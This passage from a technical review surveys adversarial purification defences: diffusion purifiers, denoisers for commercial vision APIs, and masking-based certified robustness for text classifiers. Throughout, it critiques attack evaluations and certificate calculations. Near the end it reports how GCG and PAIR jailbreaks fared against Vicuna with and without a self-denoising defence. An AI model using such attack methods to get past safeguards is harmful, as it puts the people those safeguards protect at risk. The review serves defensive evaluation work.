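If a purifier works by removing the perturbation, it should still work when its random choices are fixed. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* tests this with an attacker who also knows the purifier's random draws. It concludes that these defences rely on randomness to evade effective attack directions and cannot purify adversarial perturbations. Real attackers don't know the draws, and a defender may legitimately keep them secret. The test therefore helps show where the robustness comes from, but it exaggerates the danger to a deployed system.

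Most of the benefit that Nie and colleagues credited to randomness in DiffPure was probably due to a weakness in their attack. They tested a version whose reverse process adds no fresh noise. Its clean accuracy was about the same as the random version's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 39.9%, compared with 70.6%. They took this as evidence that randomness protects the classifier. Li and colleagues later made a similar comparison with full gradients and got 41.2% for a deterministic reverse process and 45.8% for a random one. The deterministic result was close to the earlier one, while the random result was about 25 points lower.

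Both versions still add random noise at the start, so the remaining 41% doesn't show what purification could do without it. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models*, which considers compression and geometry alongside randomness, repeats the worry that random purifiers mask gradients and so give a false sense of robustness.

Realistic output may also contribute to robustness. In *Keep It Real*, Räber, Aczel and colleagues (2025) studied image compressors as front ends because they take far less compute to attack than diffusion models and the ones tested are deterministic. One of them, CRDR, has a setting that makes reconstructions more realistic by adding plausible texture. Under 400 steps of projected gradient descent at 4/255 on ImageNet, accuracy was 7.7% with the low-realism setting and 19.2% with the high-realism setting. Some of that gain reflects better accuracy on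 clean images, which rose from 46.1% to 62.0%. At 8/255, accuracy with the high-realism setting was only 6.5%, so realism makes the attack harder but doesn't stop it.

### What a full attack costs

Räber and colleagues also attacked the improved purifier that Lee and Kim had proposed alongside their re-evaluation. This purifier processes the picture several times on a gradual noise schedule. Räber and colleagues object that Lee and Kim tested it only with the attack that had broken DiffPure and did not design a new one for it.

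They first trained a U-net to imitate the purifier so that they could use the U-net's gradients in BPDA, an experiment that took about 2,000 GPU hours. The attack failed. At 8/255 on 100 ImageNet pictures, accuracy was 69.0% under attack and 68.0% without it, so a designer who stopped there could have reported an almost perfect defence. They suspect that the U-net couldn't capture how much the purifier's output varies from run to run.

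They then cut the purifier to nine diffusion steps, few enough to backpropagate through all of them, and ran 100 steps of projected gradient descent at 8/255. They attacked 64 ImageNet pictures that the pipeline had labelled correctly. Accuracy averaged 28.1% over the second half of the attack, and only nine pictures (14.1%) kept the right label at every step.

Those percentages cover only pictures that the pipeline classified correctly before the attack. Its clean accuracy was 70.7%, so the average over all of ImageNet is 19.9% and the worst case is about 10%. The worst case is a harsh score because each picture had 100 chances to fail, with new random draws each time. Räber and colleagues don't report how many unattacked pictures would survive 100 runs, and the DiffHammer results suggest that quite a few would not.

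The attack took two days on two A100 graphics processors, a rate of 16 pictures per processor per day. Testing 5,000 pictures at that rate would take more than 300 processor-days. Lee and Kim's purification method is also slow, taking over an hour for 100 pictures on a smaller graphics processor, compared with half a second for the classifier alone. The amount of computation needed partly explains why so many results rest on a few hundred pictures, too few for a difference of two or three points to mean much.

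### Attacks that need less access or follow other limits

An attacker may not need access to the defender's purifier. Wang, Zheng and colleagues computed attacks on one purifier with three denoising steps and tested them on eight other front ends, five of them diffusion purifiers. The attacks were computed without gradients from the targets or queries to them. With a perturbation budget of only 4/255, they succeeded 80.4% of the time on average on images that every pipeline had classified correctly before the attack.

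The average includes JPEG compression and two simple filters. Even if the attack had succeeded every time against those three, its success rate against the diffusion purifiers would still have averaged about 69%. But all the pipelines shared one ResNet-50 classifier, which the attacker knew. The result therefore shows that keeping the purifier secret offers little protection, but not how well the attack would work against an unknown classifier.

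DiffBreak includes an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and replaces the per-pixel limit with a limit on a learned measure of perceptual distance. *TARO* (2026) ran this attack on CIFAR-10 and found 0.0% accuracy for both a version of DiffPure and one-step denoising. These figures aren't comparable with the results at 8/255 because the attack had a different limit. In transfer tests, Wang, Zheng and colleagues found DiffBreak less effective than their own simpler attack at the same perceptual distance, so part of its strength may come from a looser limit.

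*TARO* also proposes a purifier, which stayed substantially more robust than DiffPure under the same attack. The new purifier was also tested on adversarial images computed against DiffPure, but that test is easy to pass because the attack didn't target the new purifier. Räber and colleagues' criticism of Lee and Kim's evaluation applies here too. Researchers continue to propose new purifiers, including *NADD* (2026), which amplifies the noise. A high robust accuracy for any of them means little unless the attack backpropagated through the complete purifier. The DiffHammer results are also a reason to check how the attack handled disagreement between random runs.

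### The gap to adversarial training

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the most credible single-run figures for diffusion purifiers in front of ordinary classifiers are now between about 42% and 48%. The highest is for ADBM and comes from its designers' own tests. Adversarially trained classifiers in the same comparison scored 64% to 71%. Even AWP and TRADES, which date from 2019 and 2020, score 60.0% and 53.1% in Wang, Fu and colleagues' paper. The gap widens when an attacker has ten attempts, because repeating a query helps against a randomised purifier but not against a classifier that always gives the same answer.

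There is less evidence on ImageNet. Nie and colleagues reported 40.9% robust accuracy for DiffPure with ResNet-50 at 4/255, three points above the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 in their comparison. DiffHammer, a stronger attack, later reduced DiffPure's robust accuracy to 38.4% at the same budget, on 256 images from ten ImageNet categories chosen because they are easy to tell apart. Clean accuracy on those images was 97.0%. DiffPure is unlikely to keep 41% against DiffHammer on all thousand categories, which are harder to classify, so its original lead probably wouldn't survive.

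At 8/255, Räber and colleagues measured 38.8% to 51.1% accuracy under attack for eleven leading robust ImageNet classifiers, about twice the 19.9% they estimated for the nine-step purifier. The comparison somewhat favours the classifiers, because many of them are very large and the paper's standard attack has only ten steps.

Purifiers hold up better against small ℓ2 attacks. At an ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, Lee and Kim's attack left DiffPure with 79.5% accuracy, about the same as the 78.3% that Nie and colleagues list for the best adversarially trained classifier of the same size without extra data. With a larger classifier, DiffHammer lowered DiffPure's accuracy to 74.5%, only about six points below the 80.9% of the best adversarially trained equivalent. The purifier has the advantage of needing no training on that kind of attack, but its accuracy falls to 41.4% when the attacker gets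 ten attempts.

Putting a purifier in front of an adversarially trained classifier can lower its accuracy, even though the two defences work differently. Nie and colleagues reported higher accuracy when they combined DiffPure with such a classifier than with either alone. Wang, Fu and colleagues repeated the idea with better attacks and found that adding DiffPure to AWP lowered its accuracy at 8/255 from 60.0% to 51.8% on a single run, and to about 35% when all ten runs had to classify a picture correctly. Räber and colleagues found that their realistic compressor also reduced the accuracy of all eleven robust classifiers, on both clean and attacked pictures. They suggest that compression may discard the features those classifiers had learned to rely on.

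## One denoiser for many classifiers and for paid APIs

The diffusion model in DiffPure is trained only on images, so a defender can put the same model in front of any classifier. Many other denoisers were trained using one classifier's gradients, and it isn't obvious that they will work with another. If they do, someone with several classifiers needs to train only one denoiser. Customers of a paid API have to use a denoiser trained without the API model's gradients, because the provider doesn't share them.

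### Borrowing another classifier's denoiser

Liao and colleagues put the logit-guided denoiser they had trained with Inception v3 in front of a ResNet, a classifier with a different design. They compared it with a denoiser trained with the ResNet itself. The columns are the same as in the earlier table for Inception v3.

| Front end for the ResNet | Clean | Oblivious, 4/255 | Oblivious, 16/255 | Transfer, 4/255 | Transfer, 16/255 |
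|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.5% | 63.3% | 38.4% | 67.8% | 48.6% |
| Inception-guided denoiser | 77.4% | 75.8% | 71.7% | 76.1% | 72.7% |
| ResNet-guided denoiser | 78.4% | 76.1% | 72.9% | 76.5% | 74.6% |

The borrowed denoiser does almost as well as the ResNet's own, but it lowers clean accuracy by one more point. The 75.8% at a budget of 4 is weak evidence because the ResNet already scored 63.3% without a denoiser. Half of those attacks targeted Inception v3 alone and did the ResNet little harm. The results at a budget of 16 are more convincing, since the borrowed denoiser recovers 33 points and the ResNet's own recovers 34. However, the borrowed denoiser's training set included attacks on a ResNet, so only the guidance came entirely from another model.

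Liao and colleagues also trained a denoiser on 750 of the ImageNet categories and tested it on the other 250. It raised the classifier's accuracy from 15.4% to 73.9% at a budget of 4, and from 15.3% to 65.7% at a budget of 16. But Inception v3 was trained on all 1,000 categories, and the denoiser's loss compares all 1,000 scores, so some information about the other 250 still reached the denoiser in training. The result may not extend to categories that the guiding classifier was not trained on.

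Both experiments used oblivious attacks, so they show only that a denoiser's ability to undo familiar attacks carries over to other classifiers and categories.

### Training with surrogate classifiers

Denoised smoothing is better suited to sharing one denoiser among classifiers, because the Gaussian noise doesn't depend on the classifier. Only stability training involves a classifier, so Salman and colleagues tried it with surrogate classifiers, which the defender can differentiate and uses in place of the hidden one. The table compares the certified accuracy of denoisers trained with the protected classifier's own gradients and with surrogates.

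| Dataset and source of gradients | Radius 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, own classifier | 56% | 41% | 28% | 19% | 13% |
| CIFAR-10, surrogates | 45% | 20% | 15% | 13% | 10% |
| ImageNet, own classifier | 50% | 33% | 20% | 14% | 6% |
| ImageNet, surrogates | 48% | 31% | 19% | 12% | 4% |

Using surrogates lowers certified accuracy by only one or two points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, it lowers certified accuracy by 11 points at radius 0.25 and halves it at 0.5. The CIFAR-10 figures at larger radii are almost useless, because the surrogate-trained pipeline behind the 15% labels only 21% of clean images correctly, and a classifier that gave every image the same label would be right on 10% of them at any radius.

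The ImageNet result is probably better than someone defending an API would get. The hidden classifier was a ResNet-50, and the surrogates were a ResNet-18 and a ResNet-34, smaller versions of the same design trained on the same photographs with the same labels. A provider's model may differ from the surrogates in design, training images and labels. The CIFAR-10 surrogates were more varied, with 14 networks ranging from the large VGG-19 to the small MobileNet, but they were also trained on the same images as the hidden classifier.

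The number of surrogates a defender needs depends on how the denoiser is trained. Stability training from scratch needed all 14 to work well with the hidden CIFAR-10 classifier, especially at high noise levels. A denoiser that had first learned to reconstruct pictures did about as well with one surrogate as with 14. This is probably because training from scratch with a single classifier lets the denoiser produce patterns that only that classifier recognises. JATP had a similar problem when Zhou and colleagues removed its pixel loss. Training with 14 classifiers, or starting from faithful reconstructions, makes such patterns less likely.

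### Four commercial services

Salman and colleagues then defended Azure Computer Vision, Google Cloud Vision, AWS Rekognition and Clarifai, four commercial services whose models are secret. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and the researchers took the top label as the answer. They made 100 noisy copies of each of 100 random ImageNet pictures, with σ = 0.25, and denoised the copies before sending them. One denoiser was trained only for reconstruction, and the others were fine-tuned with a ResNet surrogate.

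On all four services, using either kind of denoiser certified more pictures than sending the noisy copies directly, so the method works even when the customer knows nothing about the model. Fine-tuning generally helped, even though the surrogates had no known connection to the services' models.

The test was too small to show much beyond that. With 100 copies per picture, no radius above 0.375 is possible, and a radius of 0.25 requires at least 95% of the labels to match. With 10,000 copies, about 85% would be enough. Salman and colleagues confirmed on Azure that 1,000 copies per picture raised certified accuracy. With only 100 pictures, a certified accuracy of 50% could easily be off by ten points in either direction, so the results are too imprecise to rank the services. The fine-tuned results are also slightly inflated, because they show the best of three denoisers, chosen separately for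 each service on the same 100 pictures.

Taking the top label as the answer also makes the radius depend partly on a service's vocabulary, which affects comparisons between services. If a service labels half of the copies "dog" and the other half "mammal", both labels are right, but the vote is tied and no radius can be certified. A service that puts "animal" first every time would get the largest possible radius for a much less useful answer.

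The number of calls explains why the test was so small:

| Copies per picture | Calls for 100 pictures, one service | Four services |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 10,000 | 1,000,000 | 4,000,000 |

The preliminary round that picks the label adds another 10,000 calls per service. At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand calls, a customer would pay about ten dollars to certify one picture with 10,000 copies. Getting only the voted label, from 100 copies, would cost a hundred times as much as an ordinary prediction.

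A provider can also replace its model. A certificate applies only to the model whose outputs were counted in the vote, so any radius the customer has stored is no longer valid after an update. If the update happens during the vote, the count mixes the answers of two classifiers and the resulting radius is valid for neither. The customer may only have to repeat the certification if the denoiser was trained on surrogates, because it doesn't depend on the old model. A denoiser fitted to the old model's answers might also need retraining.

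### Estimating the gradient from queries

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *How to Robustify Black-Box ML Models?*, object that choosing a surrogate requires knowing what kind of model it stands in for. For a medical system, a defender without the relevant expertise may not know which surrogate is suitable. Zhang and colleagues instead train the denoiser using only the hidden classifier's outputs for the queries they send.

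The defender can differentiate the denoiser, so the only missing part of the chain rule is the classifier's gradient at the denoised picture z. A zeroth-order method estimates it by changing z slightly and measuring how the loss ℓ changes. With q random directions u_i of length 1, a small step μ, and d numbers in the picture, the estimate is

$$\hat g = \frac{1}{q}\sum_{i=1}^{q}\frac{d}{\mu}\,\big(\ell(z+\mu u_i)-\ell(z)\big)\,u_i$$

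Like the SPSA attack, this method needs the classifier's scores, because a tiny change to the picture rarely changes the label.

A CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 numbers, so 192 random directions explore only a small part of the space. The gradient estimate is typically about four times as long as the true gradient, and nearly all of it is random error. The defender can remove almost all of this error by changing each number in turn, but this takes 3,072 queries per training picture at every step.

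Zhang and colleagues instead reduce the number of dimensions by inserting an autoencoder between the denoiser and the classifier. Its encoder compresses the denoised picture to 192 numbers, and its decoder turns these back into a picture. After pretraining the autoencoder, they freeze the decoder and treat it as part of the hidden classifier. Training then updates the denoiser and the encoder. The defender needs only the gradient with respect to the 192 numbers, and can estimate it with 192 queries by changing each number in turn.

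The table shows certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 classifier. Radius 0 is accuracy on unattacked pictures.

| Autoencoder | Gradient | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | Exact | 71.8% | 51.7% | 30.2% | 11.9% |
| No | 192 random directions | 44.8% | 19.2% | 5.1% | 0.3% |
| Yes | 192 random directions | 63.1% | 45.7% | 27.8% | 10.9% |
| Yes | Each of 192 numbers in turn | 72.2% | 54.9% | 35.5% | 16.4% |
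| Yes | Exact | 76.0% | 59.1% | 38.5% | 18.2% |

Query training nearly fails without the autoencoder. With it, certified accuracy at radius 0.5 is only three points below that of exact gradients with an autoencoder. Query training with the autoencoder also beats exact gradients without one, but this doesn't show that estimated gradients are better. The autoencoder adds an encoder to train and smooths the images, and it improves results with exact gradients too.

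Compression lowers certified accuracy substantially on larger images. On a ten-category subset of ImageNet, Zhang and colleagues used an autoencoder to compress each image from 150,528 numbers to 1,152. With exact gradients, adding the autoencoder lowered certified accuracy at radius 0.5 from 68.9% to 53.6%. Estimating the gradients from queries lowered it further, to 43.1%. *DeepZero* (2023), a general method for training networks without exact gradients, does not use the autoencoder. It estimates the gradient for a selected subset of coordinates, one at a time. With the same 1,152 queries per estimate, it reached 61.8%.

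### A better denoiser for query training

The denoiser's design also matters. In *Certified Zeroth-order Black-Box Defense with Robust UNet Denoiser*, Verma, Subramanyam and colleagues (2023) replaced Zhang and colleagues' DnCNN with a U-net, the type of network used in the guided denoiser, and added losses that keep the classifier's outputs for denoised pictures close to those for clean ones. Their comparison on CIFAR-10 includes a denoiser trained with surrogates.

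| Training and denoiser | Radius 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Surrogates | 74.9% | 44.6% | 18.2% | 14.4% |
| Queries, DnCNN and autoencoder | 70.9% | 53.5% | 33.2% | 12.5% |
| Queries, U-net | 77.9% | 58.9% | 38.3% | 21.9% |
| Queries, U-net and autoencoder | 79.9% | 61.3% | 42.9% | 23.2% |
| Exact gradients, U-net and autoencoder | 80.0% | 63.2% | 49.2% | 35.8% |

At radius 0.5, all three query-trained denoisers certify far more images than the one trained with surrogates. The new losses account for part of the U-net's advantage. The version with an autoencoder scored 36.0% instead of 42.9% when trained with only a loss on the predicted label.

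The smaller differences in these results may not be reliable. In another of Verma and colleagues' tests, the same design certified 30.2% of pictures at radius 0.75 when trained with 20 queries per gradient estimate, but only 23.2% when trained with 192. More queries give better gradient estimates, which shouldn't make the defence worse, so something else must be affecting the scores.

### The price of training by query

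Zhang and colleagues trained for 600 passes over CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. Each estimate takes 192 changed inputs and one unchanged input, so training takes

$$600 \times 50{,}000 \times 193 \approx 5.8\ \text{billion queries}$$

At a hypothetical price of one dollar per thousand calls, the 5.8 billion calls needed to train a denoiser for 32-by-32 pictures would cost 5.8 million dollars. At a thousand calls per second, they would take 67 days. The same number of calls would certify about 580,000 pictures with 10,000 copies each. An autoencoder that encodes each picture as 96 numbers instead of 192 would halve the cost, and with exact gradients it lost only 1.4 points at radius 0.5. On the ImageNet subset, a single pass over the 38,472 training pictures takes about 44 million calls.

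Zhang and colleagues got worse results when they started from a denoiser that already reconstructed well, which a defender might do to save queries. Certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was 26.3%, compared with 35.5% for training from scratch. Verma and colleagues found the same with their U-net. Both groups suggest that pretraining leaves the denoiser stuck in a poor local optimum. However, Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned for fewer passes and with a much lower learning rate, so the comparison isn't entirely fair to pretraining.

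Pretrained diffusion models have since removed much of the reason to train a denoiser by query. Hedayatnia and colleagues' frozen ResNet-110, the same design as in these experiments, certified 45.2% of CIFAR-10 pictures at radius 0.5 behind a diffusion model. This is slightly above Verma and colleagues' best query-trained figure, and the diffusion model needs no queries for training. The tests differ in other ways, so the small lead means little, but billions of paid calls would be worthwhile only if they brought a clear improvement. Query training makes more sense for a classifier that the defender runs locally as sealed software, where extra queries take only computing time.

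### Shared encoders such as CLIP

A denoiser is easier to share when many systems use the same network, such as CLIP, whose image encoder Xia and colleagues protected with a certified denoiser. CLIP turns both pictures and phrases into lists of numbers (embeddings) in the same space. It classifies a picture by finding the phrase, such as "a photo of a cat", whose embedding is closest to the picture's. Anyone can therefore define new categories by writing new phrases, without retraining. *Diffusion-based Cumulative Adversarial Purification for Vision Language Models* (2025), which cleans pictures for models that answer in text, notes that these models can also use CLIP's image encoder. A denoiser that protects this encoder may therefore protect many applications.

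*CLIPure* (2025) cleans the embedding instead of the picture, changing the embedding step by step to make it more probable as that of a clean picture. One version estimates this probability with a diffusion model from the image generator DALL-E 2, which works on CLIP embeddings. The other uses cosine similarity and needs no generative model. *Navigating the Trade-off* (2025), a survey of defences for models like CLIP, reports a running time 1.14 times that of plain CLIP, whereas DiffPure takes orders of magnitude longer.

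The same purifier can work with any list of categories because the categories are only phrases. *CLIPure* tests its defence with AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, ImageNet and 13 other datasets. The defence offers no certificate, though, and the defender needs access to the embedding, so a customer can't use it with an API that returns only labels.

### One attack for every model behind the denoiser

A shared denoiser may also help an attacker. In the two-pixel example, the first classifier computes 3x₁ + x₂. Suppose a second one computes x₁ − 3x₂, with a positive score again meaning the right label. Without a denoiser, the strongest attack on the first classifier lowers both pixels, which raises the second classifier's score from 0.30 to 0.50. Behind the denoiser, the scores become x₁ − x₂ and 2(x₁ − x₂). The strongest attack on either pipeline now lowers the first pixel and raises the second. This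 lowers the scores to −0.05 and −0.10, so both classifiers get the picture wrong.

The denoiser removes everything that points away from the line, which leaves both classifiers with the same weakness. Real photographs vary in far more directions, so two classifiers can still disagree about which changes matter. The shared weakness should be greatest when an attack makes the denoiser itself produce an image of the wrong subject, since a good classifier will then recognise that subject. Wang, Zheng and colleagues' attacks transferred easily between purifiers in front of one classifier. An experiment to measure the risk of sharing a purifier would have to keep the purifier the same and change the classifier.

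An attacker can use surrogates too. If the denoiser is public, the attacker can compute its exact derivative and needs a surrogate only for the hidden classifier. On ImageNet, a denoiser trained with gradients from a sibling network came within two points of one trained on the real classifier. Such gradients may well be good enough for an attack too, although an attack needs a useful gradient for one particular picture, while training can average out errors over many.

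Sharing a denoiser among classifiers doesn't weaken the certificates from denoised smoothing, which also cover attacks designed on another pipeline with the same denoiser. Each classifier still needs its own certificates, because one may assign a large majority of an input's noisy copies to the same class while another barely reaches a majority.

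## Masking words and letting a language model restore them

Denoised smoothing works on images because the defender can add a little noise to every pixel value. Words can't be changed by small amounts in this way, so the text versions hide words at random instead. Some then use a language model to fill in the hidden words before passing the text to a classifier.

### Hiding words instead of adding noise

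Attacks on text often swap a few words for near-synonyms or misspell them. *Certified Robustness to Text Adversarial Attacks by Randomized [MASK]* (Zeng, Xu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a review that reads "The tenderness of the piece is still intact." A sentiment classifier labelled it positive, but switched to negative when "untouched" replaced "intact". The simplest measure of such an attack is the number of words it changes.

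Their defence, RanMASK, adapts an image defence that hides most of the pixels:

1. Pick a fixed share of the word positions at random and replace those words with a mask symbol.
2. Classify the masked copy.
3. Repeat with fresh random positions, and return the label with the most votes.

### The guarantee against changed words

Suppose a text has h words, each copy shows k of them, and the attacker changes d. If a copy hides all the changed words, it is identical to the copy of the original text with the same positions masked, so the classifier treats both the same way. The attack can affect only copies that show at least one changed word. Their share is

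$$\Delta = 1 - \binom{h-d}{k}\Big/\binom{h}{k}$$

where the fraction is the chance that the k visible words include none of the d changed ones. In the worst case, all the affected copies originally voted for the leading label and now vote for a single rival. If the leading label starts with a share p of the votes, it still wins as long as

$$p - \Delta > \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Take a text of 20 words with 6 visible. One changed word appears in 6/20 or 30% of the copies, so the leading label needs more than 80% of the votes. With two changed words, the share of affected copies is 1 − (14/20 × 13/19), or about 52%. Even a unanimous vote could then fall to 48%, so no certificate is possible. Hiding more words helps:

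| Visible words out of 20 | Votes needed, one changed word | Two changed words | Three changed words |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| 6 | 80% | Impossible | Impossible |
| 4 | 70% | 87% | Impossible |
| 2 | 60% | 69% | 78% |

These limits come from counting positions, so a better language model can increase the share of votes for the correct class but can't certify anything in the cells marked impossible. As with pictures, the defender estimates p from a sample of copies and uses a lower confidence bound. The proof also allows a restoring model between the mask and the classifier, provided that it sees only the masked copy.

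### Certificates for news and film reviews

Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on masked text, so their classifier isn't frozen. They tested it on sorting news items into four topics (AG News) and on judging whether sentences from film reviews are positive or negative (SST-2). They report certifying more than half of the AG News texts against any change of five words, with 90% of the words hidden, and more than half of the SST-2 sentences against any change of two words, with 70% or 80% hidden.

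Both figures appear to be one word too high. The published procedure raises d until the test fails, then returns the value that failed instead of the last one that passed. Some of the resulting certificates are impossible. For SST-2 with only 20% of the words hidden, Zeng and colleagues report a one-word certificate, even though a changed word would be visible in 80% of the copies. In *CERT-ED*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2024) re-ran RanMASK on AG News with 80%, 90% and 95% of the words hidden and got medians of 2, 4 and 4 words, compared with the 3, 5 and 5 that Zeng and colleagues had reported. The correct medians are therefore probably four words for AG News and one for SST-2.

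The guarantee has a second problem. Zeng and colleagues subtract βΔ instead of Δ, where β is the share of the affected copies that had voted for the leading label. This is valid if β is calculated for the words the attacker changes. But they estimate β by averaging over random positions, find that the average is very close to p, and use p in its place. The average equals p for any classifier, so this result is no evidence that β is close to p for the words an attacker would choose.

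Suppose a 20-word review contains the word "superb", and each copy shows six words, so 30% of copies show "superb". The classifier votes "positive" on all of these and on another 45% of all copies, which gives 75% in total. The shortcut subtracts 0.75 × 30, or 22.5 points, and certifies the review against one changed word because the remaining 52.5% is a majority. But an attacker who replaces "superb" could cut the positive share to 45%. The conservative bound, which sets β to 1, subtracts all 30 points and so correctly does not certify the review.

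How many words can be hidden depends as much on the type of task as on the formula. A news item usually contains many words that indicate its topic, so a few visible ones are often enough to classify it. The sentiment of a review may depend on a single word such as "love", and if most copies hide that word, the vote is based on little evidence. On SST-2, accuracy on unaltered text fell from 92.4% with 30% of the words hidden to 81.4% with 80% hidden, and training failed with 90% hidden.

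### Votes that hide the attack's progress

Voting can also make the defence look stronger under attack than it is. TextFooler, a standard attack, swaps words for synonyms one at a time, guided by changes in the classifier's scores. A vote among nearly identical copies hardly changes until the label flips, so it provides little guidance. On AG News, with only 5% of the words hidden, which is too few to certify robustness to even one changed word, RanMASK kept 68.6% accuracy when it returned a vote and 13.2% when it averaged the classifier's scores. With 90% hidden, the gap was much smaller, at 51.9% and 47.3%. Zeng and colleagues recommend averaging the scores when testing a defence, even if the deployed system takes a vote.

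*Randomized Smoothing with Masked Inference for Adversarially Robust Text Classifications* (2023) found that a model trained on randomly masked text resisted attacks best when each prediction used a single masked copy, and became more vulnerable as the number of copies grew. The paper attributes most of the model's robustness to confusing the attack. In *Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (2023), an attack called MAYA cut RanMASK's accuracy on AG News to 19.8%.

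### One frozen model that restores and classifies

Someone who can only send prompts to a language model can't fine-tune it on masked text. *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) therefore uses the same frozen model twice, first to restore each masked copy and then, in a separate prompt, to classify the result.

The model was Alpaca, an early instruction-following language model. Its restoring prompt is an instruction to replace each mask with a suitable word and return a natural sentence of the same length. The SST-2 version also includes two worked examples, but the AG News version has only instructions. Alpaca then uses a classification prompt to label the sentiment for SST-2 or choose one of the four topics for AG News.

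When most of the words are missing, the model may write a fluent sentence with a different meaning from the original. Zhang and colleagues therefore delete the mask symbols at high masking rates and classify the words that remain. The follow-up paper by Ji, Hou and colleagues (2024), *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing*, gives the threshold for this switch as 60% in its main text and 70% in its appendix.

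The baseline is RanMASK without the restoring step. It uses the same Alpaca model with no fine-tuning, so Alpaca has to classify text full of mask symbols. Zhang and colleagues certified 100 texts from each dataset, using 500 copies per text, against changes to 1% to 10% of the words. Self-denoising did better at every level. At 5%, they report improvements of 11.5% for SST-2 and 26.3% for AG News. These may be relative gains rather than percentage points, because they elsewhere describe a rise from 57.0% to 64.5% as a 13.2% improvement.

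Alpaca didn't restore any words in those two results, because the method deletes the masks when the masking rate is high. Ji and colleagues list rates of 70% for SST-2 and 80% for AG News at that level. Alpaca filled in the masks only for attacks on up to 4% of the words in SST-2 and up to 2% in AG News. The masking rates for those attacks were 20% to 30% in SST-2 and 50% in AG News, so a changed word would be visible in at least about half of the copies, which makes it practically impossible to certify a prediction against one changed word. In a 20-word sentence, 4% is also less than one word. The certified results therefore provide no evidence that restoring words with a language model extends the guarantee to even one changed word. They do suggest that Alpaca classifies a shortened text better than one full of mask symbols.

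### Results under attack

Zhang and colleagues used Alpaca to fill in the masks when they tested the method against two attacks, DeepWordBug and TextBugger, which could alter up to 10% of the words. All the masking methods hid 5% of the words, and each figure is based on 200 texts.

| Dataset and method | Clean | DeepWordBug | TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2, Alpaca alone | 89.0% | 52.0% | 45.0% |
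| SST-2, masking only | 84.0% | 52.5% | 48.0% |
| SST-2, masking and restoring | 90.0% | 64.5% | 55.5% |
| AG News, Alpaca alone | 85.0% | 58.5% | 50.5% |
| AG News, masking only | 82.0% | 58.0% | 53.0% |
| AG News, masking and restoring | 84.0% | 70.0% | 66.0% |

Masking alone barely helps, while restoring the masked words adds 7.5 to 13 points under attack. Hiding the attacker's words can't explain much of that gain, because each changed word stays visible in about 95% of the copies. The gain more likely comes from Alpaca correcting misspellings as it rewrites the sentence, since both attacks alter characters within words. Zhang and colleagues didn't test rewriting without masking, so we can't separate the two effects.

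Ji and colleagues also tried the method on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a chat model answer harmful requests. They tested 50 harmful requests on the chat model Vicuna, with a vote over ten copies of each prompt. Against jailbreaks prepared with the attack method GCG for the undefended model, Vicuna refused every request with 15% or 30% of the words hidden, compared with 88% and 86% for masking alone. The restoring step helped less against PAIR, an attack that queries the defended model and revises its prompt. With 30% of the words hidden, Vicuna refused 68% of requests with restoring and 66% without, a difference of one request. With 5% hidden, it refused 64% with restoring and 40% without. Ji and colleagues didn't run an adaptive version of GCG, because it needs word probabilities that the voting system doesn't provide.

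### Separate denoisers for text

The restoring model can also be separate from the classifier. *Text Adversarial Purification as Defense against Adversarial Attacks* (2022) randomly masks words in several copies of the incoming text and uses BERT, a language model pretrained to predict masked words, to fill them in. *Adversarial Text Purification* (2024) instead prompts a large language model to clean the text. Both methods output ordinary text, so they work with a frozen classifier.

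*MaskPure* (2024) adds a certificate to masking and refilling. On AG News, it reports a median of two certified words and 93.1% accuracy with 70% of the words hidden. It also reports a one-word certificate with only 10% hidden. The counting argument rules this out, so the paper's figures probably have the same off-by-one error as RanMASK's.

*DiffuseDef* (2024) trains the classifier as well as a denoiser. It first trains the text encoder and classifier together against perturbations of their internal features. It then trains only a diffusion layer, placed between the encoder and the classifier, to remove random noise from those features. The defender therefore has to change the original model and needs access to its internals.

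Masking is also spreading to tasks other than classification. *RobustMask* (2025) averages over many masked copies of the text to certify models that rank documents.

### Insertions and deletions

RanMASK's certificate assumes that the attacker replaces words without changing how many there are. Huang and colleagues point out that a single inserted word voids it. Zeng and colleagues suggest adding a blank to the original text wherever the attacker inserts a word, but a defender issuing a certificate doesn't know where the insertions will be. Zeng and colleagues also concede that RanMASK can't offer a guarantee against deletions.

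Huang and colleagues' CERT-ED deletes words instead of masking them. It removes each word with a fixed probability and closes the gaps, so a copy doesn't show where words were removed. If an attacker inserts a word and the defence deletes it, nothing of the attack remains. With a deletion probability of 90%, six changed words all disappear in 0.9⁶ or 53% of copies, but seven all disappear in only 48%, less than half, so the largest possible certificate is six words. The certificate covers any mixture of insertions, deletions and substitutions.

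The table compares the two methods with 90% of the words hidden or deleted. Both fine-tune RoBERTa on text damaged in the same way, so neither has a frozen classifier. RanMASK's median covers only substitutions.

| Dataset | Average words | RanMASK, clean accuracy | Median certified words | CERT-ED, clean accuracy | Median certified edits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 38 | 92.4% | 4 | 91.7% | 3 |
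| IMDB film reviews | 231 | 86.9% | 2 | 88.3% | 2 |
| Spam detection | 228 | 97.7% | 6 | 97.8% | 6 |
| LUN unreliable news | 270 | 97.9% | 6 | 98.3% | 6 |
| Satirical news | 385 | 92.1% | 4 | 93.2% | 5 |

CERT-ED covers a wider range of attacks with almost no loss in accuracy or certified size. But its certificates still cover few edits relative to the length of the text, and a spammer could easily change more than six words in a 228-word message.

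*Text-CRS* (2023) instead certifies synonym swaps, reordering, insertions and deletions in the model's embedding space, where words are represented as numbers. It reports an average certified accuracy of 81.7%. Huang and colleagues calculate that its insertion and deletion certificates don't cover even one arbitrary edit for texts longer than two words.

### When the word count and the meaning disagree

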